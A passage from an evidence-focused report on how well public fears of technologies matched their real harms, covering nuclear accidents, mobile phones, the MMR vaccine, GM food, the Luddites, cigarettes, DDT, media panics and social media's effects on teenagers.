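Secrecy also failed to prevent fear in two of the other cases. The lead companies controlled the government's research and the Atomic Energy Commission played down the danger of fallout, but neither could prevent fear once people fell ill in public. Industry had more success with leaded petrol after 1926, when its own scientists did nearly all the research and no new disaster drew attention to the fuel. Companies can also prevent fear without keeping a danger secret. Hansen and Tickner describe manufacturing doubt as a deliberate strategy of some industry groups and think tanks, and doubt can be enough when harm develops too slowly for people to see it for themselves.

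Concealment seems to work best on hazards that are already hard to notice. This makes it difficult to tell whether people missed a hazard because it was concealed or because it was hard to notice, and both explanations are probably needed for asbestos and PFAS.

### Why three out of six is not a rate

The public became alarmed early about three of these six technologies. The cases were picked to illustrate both outcomes, so the even split doesn't show that half of all harmful technologies cause early alarm. Cigarettes or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer could have replaced any of the six.

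Six cases would be too few to estimate the share of harmful technologies that people feared, even if the cases had been chosen at random. The 95 per cent confidence interval for three out of six runs from about 12 to 88 per cent. In the invented world at the start of this report, people feared 60 per cent of the harmful technologies, but three out of six is also consistent with 20 per cent or 80 per cent.

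The count also depends on debatable decisions. Counting leaded petrol as a missed harm, because hardly anyone worried about it during the decades when it did most of its damage, would lower the score from three out of six to two. Leaving out the shoe machines for lack of proven harm would instead make it three out of five. Counting deaths rather than technologies would make the public look much better, because cars probably killed far more people than the other five combined.

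A reliable estimate of how often people fear harmful technologies in time would need a list of such technologies compiled without knowing whether people feared them. One could take every industrial substance that the International Agency for Research on Cancer lists as a cause of cancer, then search for signs of public worry from before the evidence was strong. That sample would contain mostly slow, invisible harms, which people are probably most likely to miss, so the result wouldn't apply to machines that injure people suddenly. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often people fear technologies that turn out to be safe, which this sample wouldn't measure.

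The cases are better evidence of when a lack of public fear suggests safety. A technology that could only do harm quickly and visibly is probably fairly safe if millions of people have used it for years without alarm. But public calm is very weak evidence of safety for a technology that could cause cancer after thirty years, because people were just as calm about asbestos.

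## Which widespread fears far exceeded the harm?

By the 1970s many people expected nuclear power to cause an enormous number of deaths. It has killed people, but far fewer than its opponents expected. Many people later came to believe that mobile phones cause brain cancer, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, or that genetically modified food is unsafe to eat. Researchers have looked hard for these harms and have found little or no sign of them.

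### What opponents of nuclear power expected

Nuclear power was popular at first. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Scientific American's review of a book by the historian Spencer Weart, reports that three quarters of Americans in a 1956 survey supported it, even though fallout from bomb tests was already frightening people. After the 1963 test ban treaty, people transferred much of that fear to reactors.

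Slovic and colleagues report that by the late 1970s, opponents of nuclear power expected an accident that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, and permanently damage a vast area. They were right to expect accidents, as reactors melted down in Pennsylvania in 1979, Ukraine in 1986 and Japan in 2011.

### How many people did the accidents kill?

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The commission estimates that about 2 million people in the area received an average dose of one millirem, roughly what people get from natural sources in a day and a half.

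Chernobyl was much worse. Two workers died in the explosion. Another 134 had acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within three months, according to WHO (2011). Radioactive iodine also got into milk. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, 15 of whom had died. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* estimates that radiation caused about 4,800 of the thyroid cancers diagnosed up to 2015, and that these will eventually kill between 96 and 385 people. It estimates the accident's total death toll at 300 to 500.

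Other estimates are far higher. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed workers, evacuees and residents. A WHO report the next year raised this to 9,000 by adding people in less contaminated areas, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. WHO's cancer agency projected 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Greenpeace used cancer statistics from Belarus to predict 93,000, according to Down To Earth's *Figure it out* (2006).

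Most of the disagreement is about people who received very small doses. As with bomb fallout, the higher estimates multiply a small risk by a very large population, assuming that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. The News International's *Chernobyl's ongoing toll* explains how a 2016 report estimated 40,000 deaths by multiplying everyone's combined dose, 400,000 person-sieverts, by a 10 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Using a risk of 5 per cent, as radiation-protection bodies often do, would halve the estimate. Leaving out everyone with a tiny dose would reduce it much further.

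Nobody could detect 16,000 additional deaths from Chernobyl by counting cancers in Europe, because more than 100 million people now living there will die of cancer anyway. The UN Information Service reported in 2011 that thyroid cancer was the only radiation effect scientists had found among the general public in the three worst-affected countries.

Our World in Data suspects that small doses of radiation do no harm, partly because cancer rates in Ukraine were not higher nearer the plant. But the radiation epidemiologist Mark Little (2026), in *Health effects on humans*, reviewed studies of people who received their Chernobyl doses slowly and found cancer risks per unit of dose similar to those in people exposed all at once. Some of the people exposed slowly had fairly large total doses, so the studies don't show what happens at the tiny doses most Europeans received. Little also found no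 evidence for another common fear, that exposed parents passed on extra mutations to their children.

Nobody developed acute radiation sickness from the Fukushima accident, although the Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. UN scientists expect no detectable rise in cancer among the public. Yet Gapminder's *Fear of nuclear* cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 76 per cent of people in Japan believed that food from Fukushima was dangerous.

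Anyone who accepts the 40,000 figure for Chernobyl should apply the same method to Fukushima. Little gives a total population dose of 32,000 person-sieverts for the first ten years. That would mean about 3,200 eventual deaths at a 10 per cent risk of death per sievert, or 1,600 at 5 per cent. If the straight-line assumption is right, those deaths would be real, but they are still a tiny fraction of what opponents expected from a triple meltdown.

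### Nuclear power against coal

A fair comparison must account for how much electricity each source produces. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths per terawatt-hour. One terawatt-hour would supply about 150,000 people in the European Union for a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. Nuclear power kills about 0.03, based on 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths were due to the evacuation.

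The figure of 433 is disputable, but a higher Chernobyl toll doesn't change the ranking. The table shows the calculation with other estimates.

| Deaths assumed for Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal's death rate compared with nuclear's |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | About 870 times higher |
| 16,000 | 0.19 | 130 times higher |
| 40,000 | 0.44 | 56 times higher |
| 93,000 | 0.98 | 25 times higher |

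The coal figure is probably too low for the world. It comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have good pollution controls, and newer research suggests the global rate could be four to nine times higher. But the nuclear figure also omits something, radiation exposure from uranium mining. Our World in Data thinks including mining for every source would make coal look even worse.

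### The 2026 study of American counties

The main new doubt about nuclear power is whether reactors cause harm even when they are working normally. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared American counties from 2000 to 2018 and found more cancer deaths in those closer to plants, after adjusting for income, smoking and other differences. It measured proximity using each county's distance from every plant within 200 kilometres. If the plants caused this difference, they would account for 115,586 deaths.

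Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Proximity to nuclear power plants associated with increased cancer mortality* (2026) associates about 6,400 cancer deaths a year with living near nuclear plants. If the plants caused these deaths, that would be a serious toll. American reactors generate about 780 terawatt-hours a year, so the rate would be about eight deaths per terawatt-hour, a third of the European figure for coal.

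But the study didn't measure anyone's radiation dose. Its senior author, Petros Koutrakis, told Nuclear News that being closer to a source self-evidently means more exposure (*Nuclear power plant proximity study sparks controversy*, 2026). That is true, but the difference matters little if exposure is negligible everywhere. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of cancer mortality*, the environmental scientist Jim Smith says that doses near working plants are far below those from natural sources and medical scans. The epidemiologist Amy Berrington adds that the effect is much too large to be caused by such doses, and that the risk was highest in older people, whereas radiation usually does more harm to people exposed when young.

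The more likely explanation is that counties near reactors differ in ways the adjustments missed. Richard Wakeford, another epidemiologist, recalls an earlier county study in which radon seemed to protect people from lung cancer, because the study hadn't properly accounted for individuals' smoking. An earlier study by the same Harvard team, *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts, USA*, found that the extra risk became negligible beyond about 25 kilometres, which makes an effect across whole counties harder to believe. Alwadi and colleagues say that their results can't establish a cause. A study that measured doses and separated the types of cancer would be a much better test.

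### Did the fear make reactors safe?

Defenders of the public can reply that reactors killed few people partly because frightened voters demanded strict rules. The NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident* says that changes to training, emergency planning and oversight after 1979 significantly improved safety. The Soviet Union, where the public had no such influence, built the Chernobyl reactors without a containment structure. Its government admitted the 1986 accident only after detectors in Sweden picked up the fallout, and children kept drinking contaminated milk.

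This reply is partly right, and nobody can say how many accidents the rules prevented. But the Three Mile Island accident killed no one, even under the older, weaker rules. Chernobyl gives some idea of how bad an accident can be without the safeguards Western protesters wanted. The core burned in the open air for days and the authorities responded slowly, yet even Greenpeace's estimate of the deaths is below the hundreds of thousands that opponents feared. So better regulation may explain why accidents were rare, but it can't fully explain why the worst one killed fewer people than feared.

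A second reply is that a few decades are too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare, as hydropower shows. Dam failures and other hydropower accidents killed about 176,000 people between 1965 and 2021, and about 171,000 of them died in the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao Dam in China. Without that collapse, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour instead of 1.3, so someone assessing dams in 1974 would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about 30.

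Nuclear power could still have an accident as deadly as the Banqiao dam failure. If a disaster has not happened in 57 years and its yearly chance is constant, that chance could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The record therefore doesn't rule out accidents that kill 100,000 people and happen about once every 20 years. At recent levels of output, such accidents would add about two deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a tenth of coal's rate. Equally frequent accidents that killed a million people would add about 20, close to coal's rate. The short record therefore doesn't undermine the claim that nuclear power is safer than coal unless a single accident could kill a million people, and Chernobyl is decent evidence that one couldn't. It is much less certain that nuclear power is as safe as wind or solar power.

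### Mobile phones and brain cancer

In 1993 a Florida man, David Reynard, said on American television that radiation from a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. He sued the manufacturer, but a judge dismissed the case for lack of scientific support. Coda Story describes what followed, including a market for useless radiation shields in the early 2000s and arson attacks on 5G masts in Europe, Australia and New Zealand during the Covid-19 pandemic. Yet billions of people bought phones and held them to their heads, so most of them can't have been very worried.

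The fear had some basis, since early studies provided little evidence about long-term use. In their 2013 review, Hansen and Tickner classed phones as a case where "the jury is still out". Most expert reviews had found no hazard in the first ten years of use, but some small studies had found slightly more tumours after that. Pooled data from Britain and the Nordic countries also showed more gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on the side of the head where people held their phones. In 2011, WHO's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as possibly carcinogenic.

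Studies that ask patients about their past phone use can be unreliable, because someone with a tumour on the left side of the head may come to remember holding the phone there. The COSMOS study avoided this problem by recording phone use first and then following more than 250,000 people in five European countries. Its results, published in 2024, showed no extra brain tumours among people who had spent more time on calls.

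WHO commissioned a full review, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population*, which Karipidis and colleagues published the same year. It combined 63 studies from 22 countries. The risk of glioma in phone users was 1.01 times the risk in non-users, with a plausible range from 11 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher, and it did not rise with ten or more years of use. The reviewers had moderate confidence that phones don't cause brain cancer, which is about as much confidence as studies of this kind usually allow.

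The remaining sceptics can cite a 2025 review, also done for WHO, in which Mevissen and colleagues reported strong evidence that radio waves cause gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. In the best-known of these experiments, American government scientists exposed the rats' whole bodies for about nine hours a day over two years, and the exposed rats lived longer than the unexposed ones. It is hard to know what these results mean for people. Brain cancer rates have stayed roughly flat since the 1990s, which suggests that phones don't have a large effect on humans, but a small effect after several decades of heavy use is still possible.

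### The measles vaccine and autism

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom had autism. They suggested a link to the MMR vaccine, relying largely on parents' memories of when the symptoms began. Children receive the vaccine at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism, so some will show signs soon after vaccination by coincidence.

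The scare put some parents off the vaccine, and in England the share of two-year-olds who had received it fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Measles is so contagious that about 95 per cent of people need to be immune to stop it spreading.

The journalist Brian Deer later showed that Wakefield had taken money from lawyers who were preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers, and that the paper had misreported the children's medical histories. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. The fraud doesn't prove that the vaccine is safe, but much larger studies have tested whether it causes autism. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. Vaccinated children were 7 per cent less likely than unvaccinated children to be diagnosed with autism, with a plausible range from 15 per cent less likely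 to 2 per cent more likely. The vaccine did not raise the risk even among children with an autistic brother or sister.

Of the four fears, the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism has the least remaining evidence. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small. But the CDC produced no new evidence against the MMR vaccine, and the following month WHO's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed that vaccines don't cause autism.

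### Genetically modified food

In polls, people worry more about genetically modified food than most scientists think they should. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48 per cent of people said such food was unsafe to eat and only 13 per cent said it was safe. In earlier Pew polling, 88 per cent of members of a large American scientific society considered it safe, compared with 37 per cent of American adults.

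Americans and Canadians have eaten genetically modified soy and maize since the 1990s, while western Europeans have eaten very little. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared health trends in the two regions and found no sign that modified food had increased cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies. The comparison is crude, because diets differ in many other ways, and it could easily miss a small effect. But the committee also looked at animal feeding studies and chemical analyses of the crops, and found no good reason to think that the food on sale was riskier than ordinary food.

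The best-known contrary result came from the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, who reported in 2012 that rats fed genetically modified maize developed large tumours. The study had only ten rats in each group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal that published it retracted it the next year, and another journal later republished it.

The safety of existing crops doesn't guarantee that every future crop will be safe. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut protein into soybeans to make better animal feed. Tests showed that the protein would cause reactions in people with nut allergies, and the company dropped the product before selling it. The fear that genetic modification could introduce an allergen was therefore correct, but testing prevented the harm.

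Many people oppose modified crops for reasons other than health. They dislike companies owning patents on seeds, or worry about farmers depending on one supplier and one weedkiller. Evidence that the food is safe to eat isn't relevant to these objections. The National Academies agreed that weeds resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate had become a major problem for farmers in some places. Health fears about modified food look like a false alarm, but not every opponent had those fears.

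### What did the fears cost?

The evacuation around Fukushima appears to have killed far more people than radiation has to date. More than 160,000 people left their homes, some under orders and others out of fear, and by September 2020 the Japanese government had attributed 2,313 deaths to the stress and disruption. Death rates among evacuated nursing-home residents rose by 50 to 200 per cent, according to Little. A study cited by Gapminder counted 61 deaths among very old, critically ill people during the hasty evacuation.

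Exaggerated fear did not cause all of these deaths. The earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the region's hospitals and roads, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the evacuation. Officials had to decide on evacuations before the reactors were under control. Some evacuation was sensible, and it spared people an unknown amount of radiation. The clearer mistakes were moving frail patients without proper care and keeping so many people away for so long.

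Chernobyl frightened people who had received very little radiation. WHO reports that exposed populations had twice the usual level of anxiety symptoms. It also reports that a high rate of abortions may have lowered the birth rate in contaminated areas, although the doses most people received were unlikely to have much effect on pregnancies.

Closing reactors can also kill people, depending on what replaces them. An average reactor generates about six terawatt-hours a year. Based on Our World in Data's European figures, replacing that electricity with coal power would cause nearly 150 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas power about 18. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the extra pollution, mostly from coal, killed about 1,100 people a year. Over a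 decade, deaths at that rate would exceed most official estimates of the Chernobyl death toll.

Japan shut down its reactors too, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people in 21 large cities used less heating as a result, and that the cold caused about 1,280 extra deaths by 2014. Like the German figure, this estimate comes from a statistical model of what would have happened otherwise, so it could be far off.

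Fear is harder to blame for the long decline of nuclear construction in the United States. Scientific American's reviewer, David Ropeik, thinks that phobia about nuclear power produced a coal-based energy policy that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Protests delayed construction and raised costs, but reactors were also expensive for other reasons, and nobody knows how many more reactors utilities would have built without the protests.

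The vaccine scare let measles return. England and Wales had 56 confirmed cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. In 2012 and 2013 an outbreak around Swansea, where a local newspaper had campaigned against the vaccine in the 1990s, infected about 1,200 people and killed one. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 cases and three deaths. The autism claim is one of several reasons that parents refuse vaccines, so it is responsible for only some of these cases and deaths.

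Fear of genetically modified food may have done harm, mostly by keeping people from its benefits. Scientists developed golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, to help prevent blindness and death in poor children. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but a court stopped its cultivation in 2024 after opponents sued. Critics blame the opposition for a great many deaths over the preceding two decades. But early versions of the rice yielded poorly, and it would have saved lives only if farmers had grown it and families had eaten enough of it, so any figure for those deaths is largely a guess.

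## When did people fear the right technology for the wrong reason?

Opponents of cigarettes in the early 1900s worried that smoking would corrupt boys. They were right to oppose cigarettes, but the harm came from lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, which went on to kill many millions of people.

### Handloom weavers and the Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, mostly between 1811 and 1816. Their complaints were narrower than the fear now associated with their name, that machines will take everybody's jobs. The knitting frames they broke in Nottinghamshire were an old design, and the knitters objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut pay. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that wove cloth on steam-powered looms.

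Cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms did lose their living. In 1806 they earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as workers in cotton factories. Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that their pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. Prices did not fall nearly enough to compensate. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

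For handloom weavers, unemployment came much later than poverty. Between 1806 and 1820, their number rose from 184,000 to 240,000, and the number of cotton factory workers rose from 90,000 to 126,000. The industry employed a third more people, but their average pay fell from about 200 pence to 108. By the early 1860s, only a few thousand handloom weavers were left.

Power looms probably weren't the main cause of the early fall in hand weavers' pay. Britain had only about 14,150 of them in 1820. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016), they ran at about the speed of a good hand weaver, although factories worked them for longer hours. They could have replaced perhaps 20,000 weavers, less than a tenth of the trade. Weaving was also easy to learn, and high wages had attracted a great many people. Wages were high because cheap machine-spun yarn had created a huge demand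 for weavers in the 1790s. Power looms are easier to blame for the end of the trade, since there were at least 100,000 of them by 1833.

The economist David Ricardo recognised later than the weavers did that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not, then added a chapter to his textbook in 1821 to say he had changed his mind. His earlier view fitted the history of spinning, where rioters attacked machines in 1779 but the growth of weaving soon provided other work.

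Acemoglu and Johnson, who think AI could also hurt workers, explain why an industry can pay less as it becomes more productive. Wages depend on how much one additional worker is worth to an employer, and a machine can lower that amount even as it raises output per worker. Wages recover if the technology also creates new tasks for people and workers have enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains. In 1820, British workers had few new tasks and little bargaining power. Average real wages across the economy barely rose until some time in the 1830s, but lasting mass unemployment did not follow.

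### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961, and many people blamed automation. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that keeping everyone employed while machines replaced men was the major domestic challenge of the decade. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent his successor, Lyndon Johnson, a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They predicted that computers and automatic machinery would soon need so few workers that most people could no longer rely on a job for their income, and proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income.

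The predicted unemployment did not happen. The number of employed Americans rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 79 million in 1970, and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969. The Vietnam War helped by raising government spending and drafting young men. A national commission concluded in 1966 that weak demand, not automation, had caused most of the earlier unemployment.

Some trades did shrink permanently. American soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 people in 1950 and 140,000 in 1970, although they produced more coal in 1970. Many Appalachian mining towns never found another employer to replace the mines. A prediction that machines would end most jobs could have been right for a mining county, even though it was wrong for the whole country.

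### Cigarettes

Machines made cigarettes cheap in the 1880s, and by the early 1920s fifteen American states had banned their sale at one time or another. Campaigners such as Lucy Page Gaston, who founded an anti-cigarette league in Chicago in 1899, argued that smoking led boys into crime and weakened their bodies and wills. Others worried about fire. Thomas Edison, who smoked cigars but refused to employ cigarette smokers, wrote in 1914 that the main danger came from the burning paper wrapper, which gave off a substance that permanently damaged the brain.

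People were right to fear that smoking would cause fires, but fires were a small part of the harm. In the 2010s, fires started by smoking materials killed roughly 600 Americans a year, while smoking-related diseases killed about 480,000.

Hardly anyone worried about lung cancer, which was then rare and takes decades to develop. German researchers linked it to smoking in 1939 and 1943, but few people elsewhere noticed. The evidence became hard to dismiss in 1950, when American and British teams each published large studies. In the British study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who had other diseases. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others.

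By then the early campaign had collapsed. Cigarettes had become popular with soldiers in the First World War, and the last state ban ended in 1927. Boys who smoked had not all turned to crime, so the campaigners' warnings looked foolish just as millions were taking up smoking. Cigarette consumption per American adult didn't peak until 1963.

### DDT

Armies used the insecticide DDT against lice and mosquitoes in the 1940s, and farmers then sprayed it on crops. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned that it was killing birds, and she devoted a chapter to pesticides and human cancer.

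Rachel Carson was right that DDT harmed birds. DDT breaks down into a chemical that builds up in fish and in the birds that eat them. In the late 1960s, researchers showed that this chemical was associated with thinner eggshells, which cracked under the parents' weight. In 1963, observers counted only 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska. The government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and by 2007 there were nearly 10,000 pairs, though the eagles also benefited from protection from hunters and from losing fewer nesting sites.

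It is still unclear whether DDT causes cancer in people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, citing limited evidence in people. Most studies of women exposed as adults have found no link with breast cancer, but a Californian study found a higher risk in women exposed as young girls.

Mazur's count of true and false warnings is hard to apply to a case like this. *Resources* describes his DDT case as a claim that the chemical caused cancer in people and also harmed a wide range of wildlife. Marking the whole claim true because DDT harmed eagles would also count the fear of cancer as correct, while marking it false would ignore the harm to eagles. Scoring the two claims separately would be better.

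### Radio, comics, television and video games

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared the addicted children to alcoholics. Few parents today would object to a child listening to radio plays.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that each new medium sets off the same cycle. The public starts to worry about children, and politicians promise to act but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have little theory left over from the previous medium, so they start again by asking whether the new one harms all children. They slowly learn that its effects depend on the child and the content. Before they can give useful advice, another medium arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

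Researchers began asking whether radio, comics, television, video games and social media were addictive almost as soon as each appeared. Mansfield et al. (2025) warn that research on AI and children could repeat the mistakes of this earlier research.

Orben's account explains why a fear can disappear without anyone disproving it. Parents stopped worrying about radio because they had television to worry about. The fact that they no longer fear radio is therefore poor evidence that it was harmless, although nobody has found that it did much damage.

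Some of the specific fears have better evidence against them. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and lawmakers restricted them, but teenage aggression remained a problem. Later critics found serious faults in his methods. Researchers still argue about whether violent video games make players slightly more aggressive. But youth violence in the United States fell sharply from the mid-1990s while games were spreading, so games can't have been the main influence on it.

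Most of the public debate about television was about violence, but television may have done a different kind of harm by making children gain weight. In 1999 the paediatrician Thomas Robinson reported on a trial in which children at one Californian school learned to cut down on television, videos and video games. Over the school year, their body mass index rose by about 0.45 points less than that of children at a similar school. With one school in each group, some other difference between the schools could explain the result. If television was the cause, parents who limited viewing because of the violence may have protected their children from gaining weight.

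### Social media and teenagers

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers have risen since about 2012, when many of them were getting smartphones. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is unsafe for teenagers and that its spread was a substantial cause of the rise. They are more confident of the first claim, because it is hard to prove what caused a national trend. In *The Kids Are All Right Online*, Ferguson (2026) objects that graphs of such trends often cover too few years and that rates can rise and fall without a known cause.

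Both sides of the debate over social media and mental health use the same surveys. A 2022 review of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of well-being. For depression and anxiety alone, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.18, so social media use accounts for about 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in symptoms. Yet in a British survey of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than one hour. These results are compatible because a correlation across all teenagers can be small even if the heaviest users are much worse off.

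Depression may also lead teenagers to use social media, so studies that follow the same people over time are more useful. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* analysed yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every 100 had serious depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour. If heavier use caused this difference, and half of all teenagers moved from light to heavier use, about three more in every 100 teenagers would have such symptoms. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. But *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, a three-year study of more than 25,000 English adolescents, found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

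Experiments can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning some people to cut down on social media. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 32 such trials, in which cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations. This means the average person who cut down was less depressed than about 58 per cent of those who didn't. Ferguson's analysis of 27 studies found an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, with a plausible range that included zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he included very short breaks, which can make people irritable, and some studies that didn't test cutting down. Another team reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones helped by about 0.16 standard deviations.

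Even perfect trials of this kind might not settle the argument. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they test what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while everyone else stays. Haidt's claim is about what happened when nearly all teenagers spent years on social media. If friends arrange parties on an app, someone who quits may miss the parties, but if nobody used the app, the friends would arrange them some other way. In one American study, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to give it up if most of their fellow students quit too. Felton's point weakens the argument that small trial effects clear social media of blame, but it also means that trials that find quitting helps can't show that social media caused the national rise in depression.

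Studies of whole regions come closer to testing Haidt's claim. Researchers found that mental health worsened as high-speed internet spread through Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, especially among young people and women. But fast internet also brought games, pornography and other reasons to stay up late, so social media may have caused only part of the effect.

Official reviewers have disagreed as well. In 2023 the US Surgeon General called for tighter limits on children's access to social media. The National Academies later concluded that research did not show social media had changed adolescent health across the population. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared these two reports with advice from the American Psychological Association in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026). The three organizations cited similar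 kinds of research, but less than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped.

Haidt and Rausch argue that the alarm over phones differs from the one over comics because parents see their own children change after getting a phone. But children tend to get phones at about the age when depression becomes more common, so some parents will see a change by coincidence, as some did after the MMR vaccine.

Australia has been running a larger test since December 2025, when it began requiring platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Stanford Social Media Lab's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* reports that the share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52 to 42 per cent, and half of those who still had one said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. Any effect on mental health will be hard to detect unless more children leave. Researchers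 will track young people in Wales before and after a similar ban in Britain, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh study to test mental health impact of under-16s social media ban* (2026).

Heavy social media use probably makes some teenagers more depressed, particularly younger ones, but nobody knows how much of the national rise in teenage depression it explains. Other harms are much less disputed. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Parents who worried about social media were right that it could harm their children, even if the fear about depression proves exaggerated.

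### Did past critics foresee the changes correctly?

*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay, defends people whose fears of technology now seem silly. It claims that past critics usually foresaw the changes correctly and were wrong only about whether the changes would be bad.

Some feared losses did happen, but people came to accept them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories. Few people today can recite a long poem, but hardly anyone would give up books to regain that skill. Pedestrians in the 1920s were also right that cars would take away their freedom to use the streets, and most people now accept that loss.

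Several critics were wrong about facts, so no change in values would make them right. *The Triple Revolution* predicted an economy that didn't arrive. Wertham was probably wrong about what caused delinquency, and Edison was wrong about what made cigarettes dangerous.

The weavers are a problem for the claim that critics foresaw changes but misjudged their value. They foresaw that they would become poor, and they were right that this was bad. Later generations got cheap cloth, but that did not help a weaver who earned less than half his old wage for the rest of his working life. When critics are said to have misjudged the value of a change, it is often because other people, born later, enjoyed the benefits.

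Later approval is also a weak test because technologies can change what people value. Someone who grew up with cars probably thinks it normal for pedestrians to keep out of the road. A person from 1910 might see that attitude as evidence that cars had damaged people's judgement as well as their streets. But values can also change because people learn something, and many early critics had never tried the technology they condemned.

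### When does a misdirected fear deserve credit?

A fear can be useful even if its reasons are wrong, as long as acting on it would have reduced the real harm.

| Technology | Harm people named | Harm that came | Would acting on the fear have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Weavers losing their living | Falling pay, then the end of the trade | A minimum wage might have; breaking looms probably wouldn't |
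| Automation in the 1960s | Permanent mass unemployment | Job losses in trades such as mining | A guaranteed income would have helped those who lost jobs |
| Cigarettes | Immorality, brain damage, fire | Lung cancer, heart disease, some fires | Yes, if people gave up tobacco altogether |
| DDT | Human cancer, dead birds | Fewer birds of prey; cancer uncertain | Yes, because a ban protects birds whatever the reason for it |
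| Television | Violence | Possibly weight gain | Yes, if children watched less; no, if they only switched programmes |

Fearing a technology for the wrong reason does little harm if people avoid it completely, but it matters more if they try to make it safer. Someone who believed Edison's claim that the paper wrapper made cigarettes harmful could have bought cigarettes with a different wrapper, or taken up cigars as he did, and still been in danger. Parents who worried only about violence on television could have let a child watch nonviolent cartoons all day.

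Even if a fear proved useful in practice, it shows that people were good at detecting danger only if what worried them had some connection with the harm. Campaigners who disliked cigarettes because smokers seemed immoral were lucky, since they would have felt the same about a harmless habit with the same reputation. Edison deserves slightly more credit because he suspected that inhaling the products of burning was dangerous.

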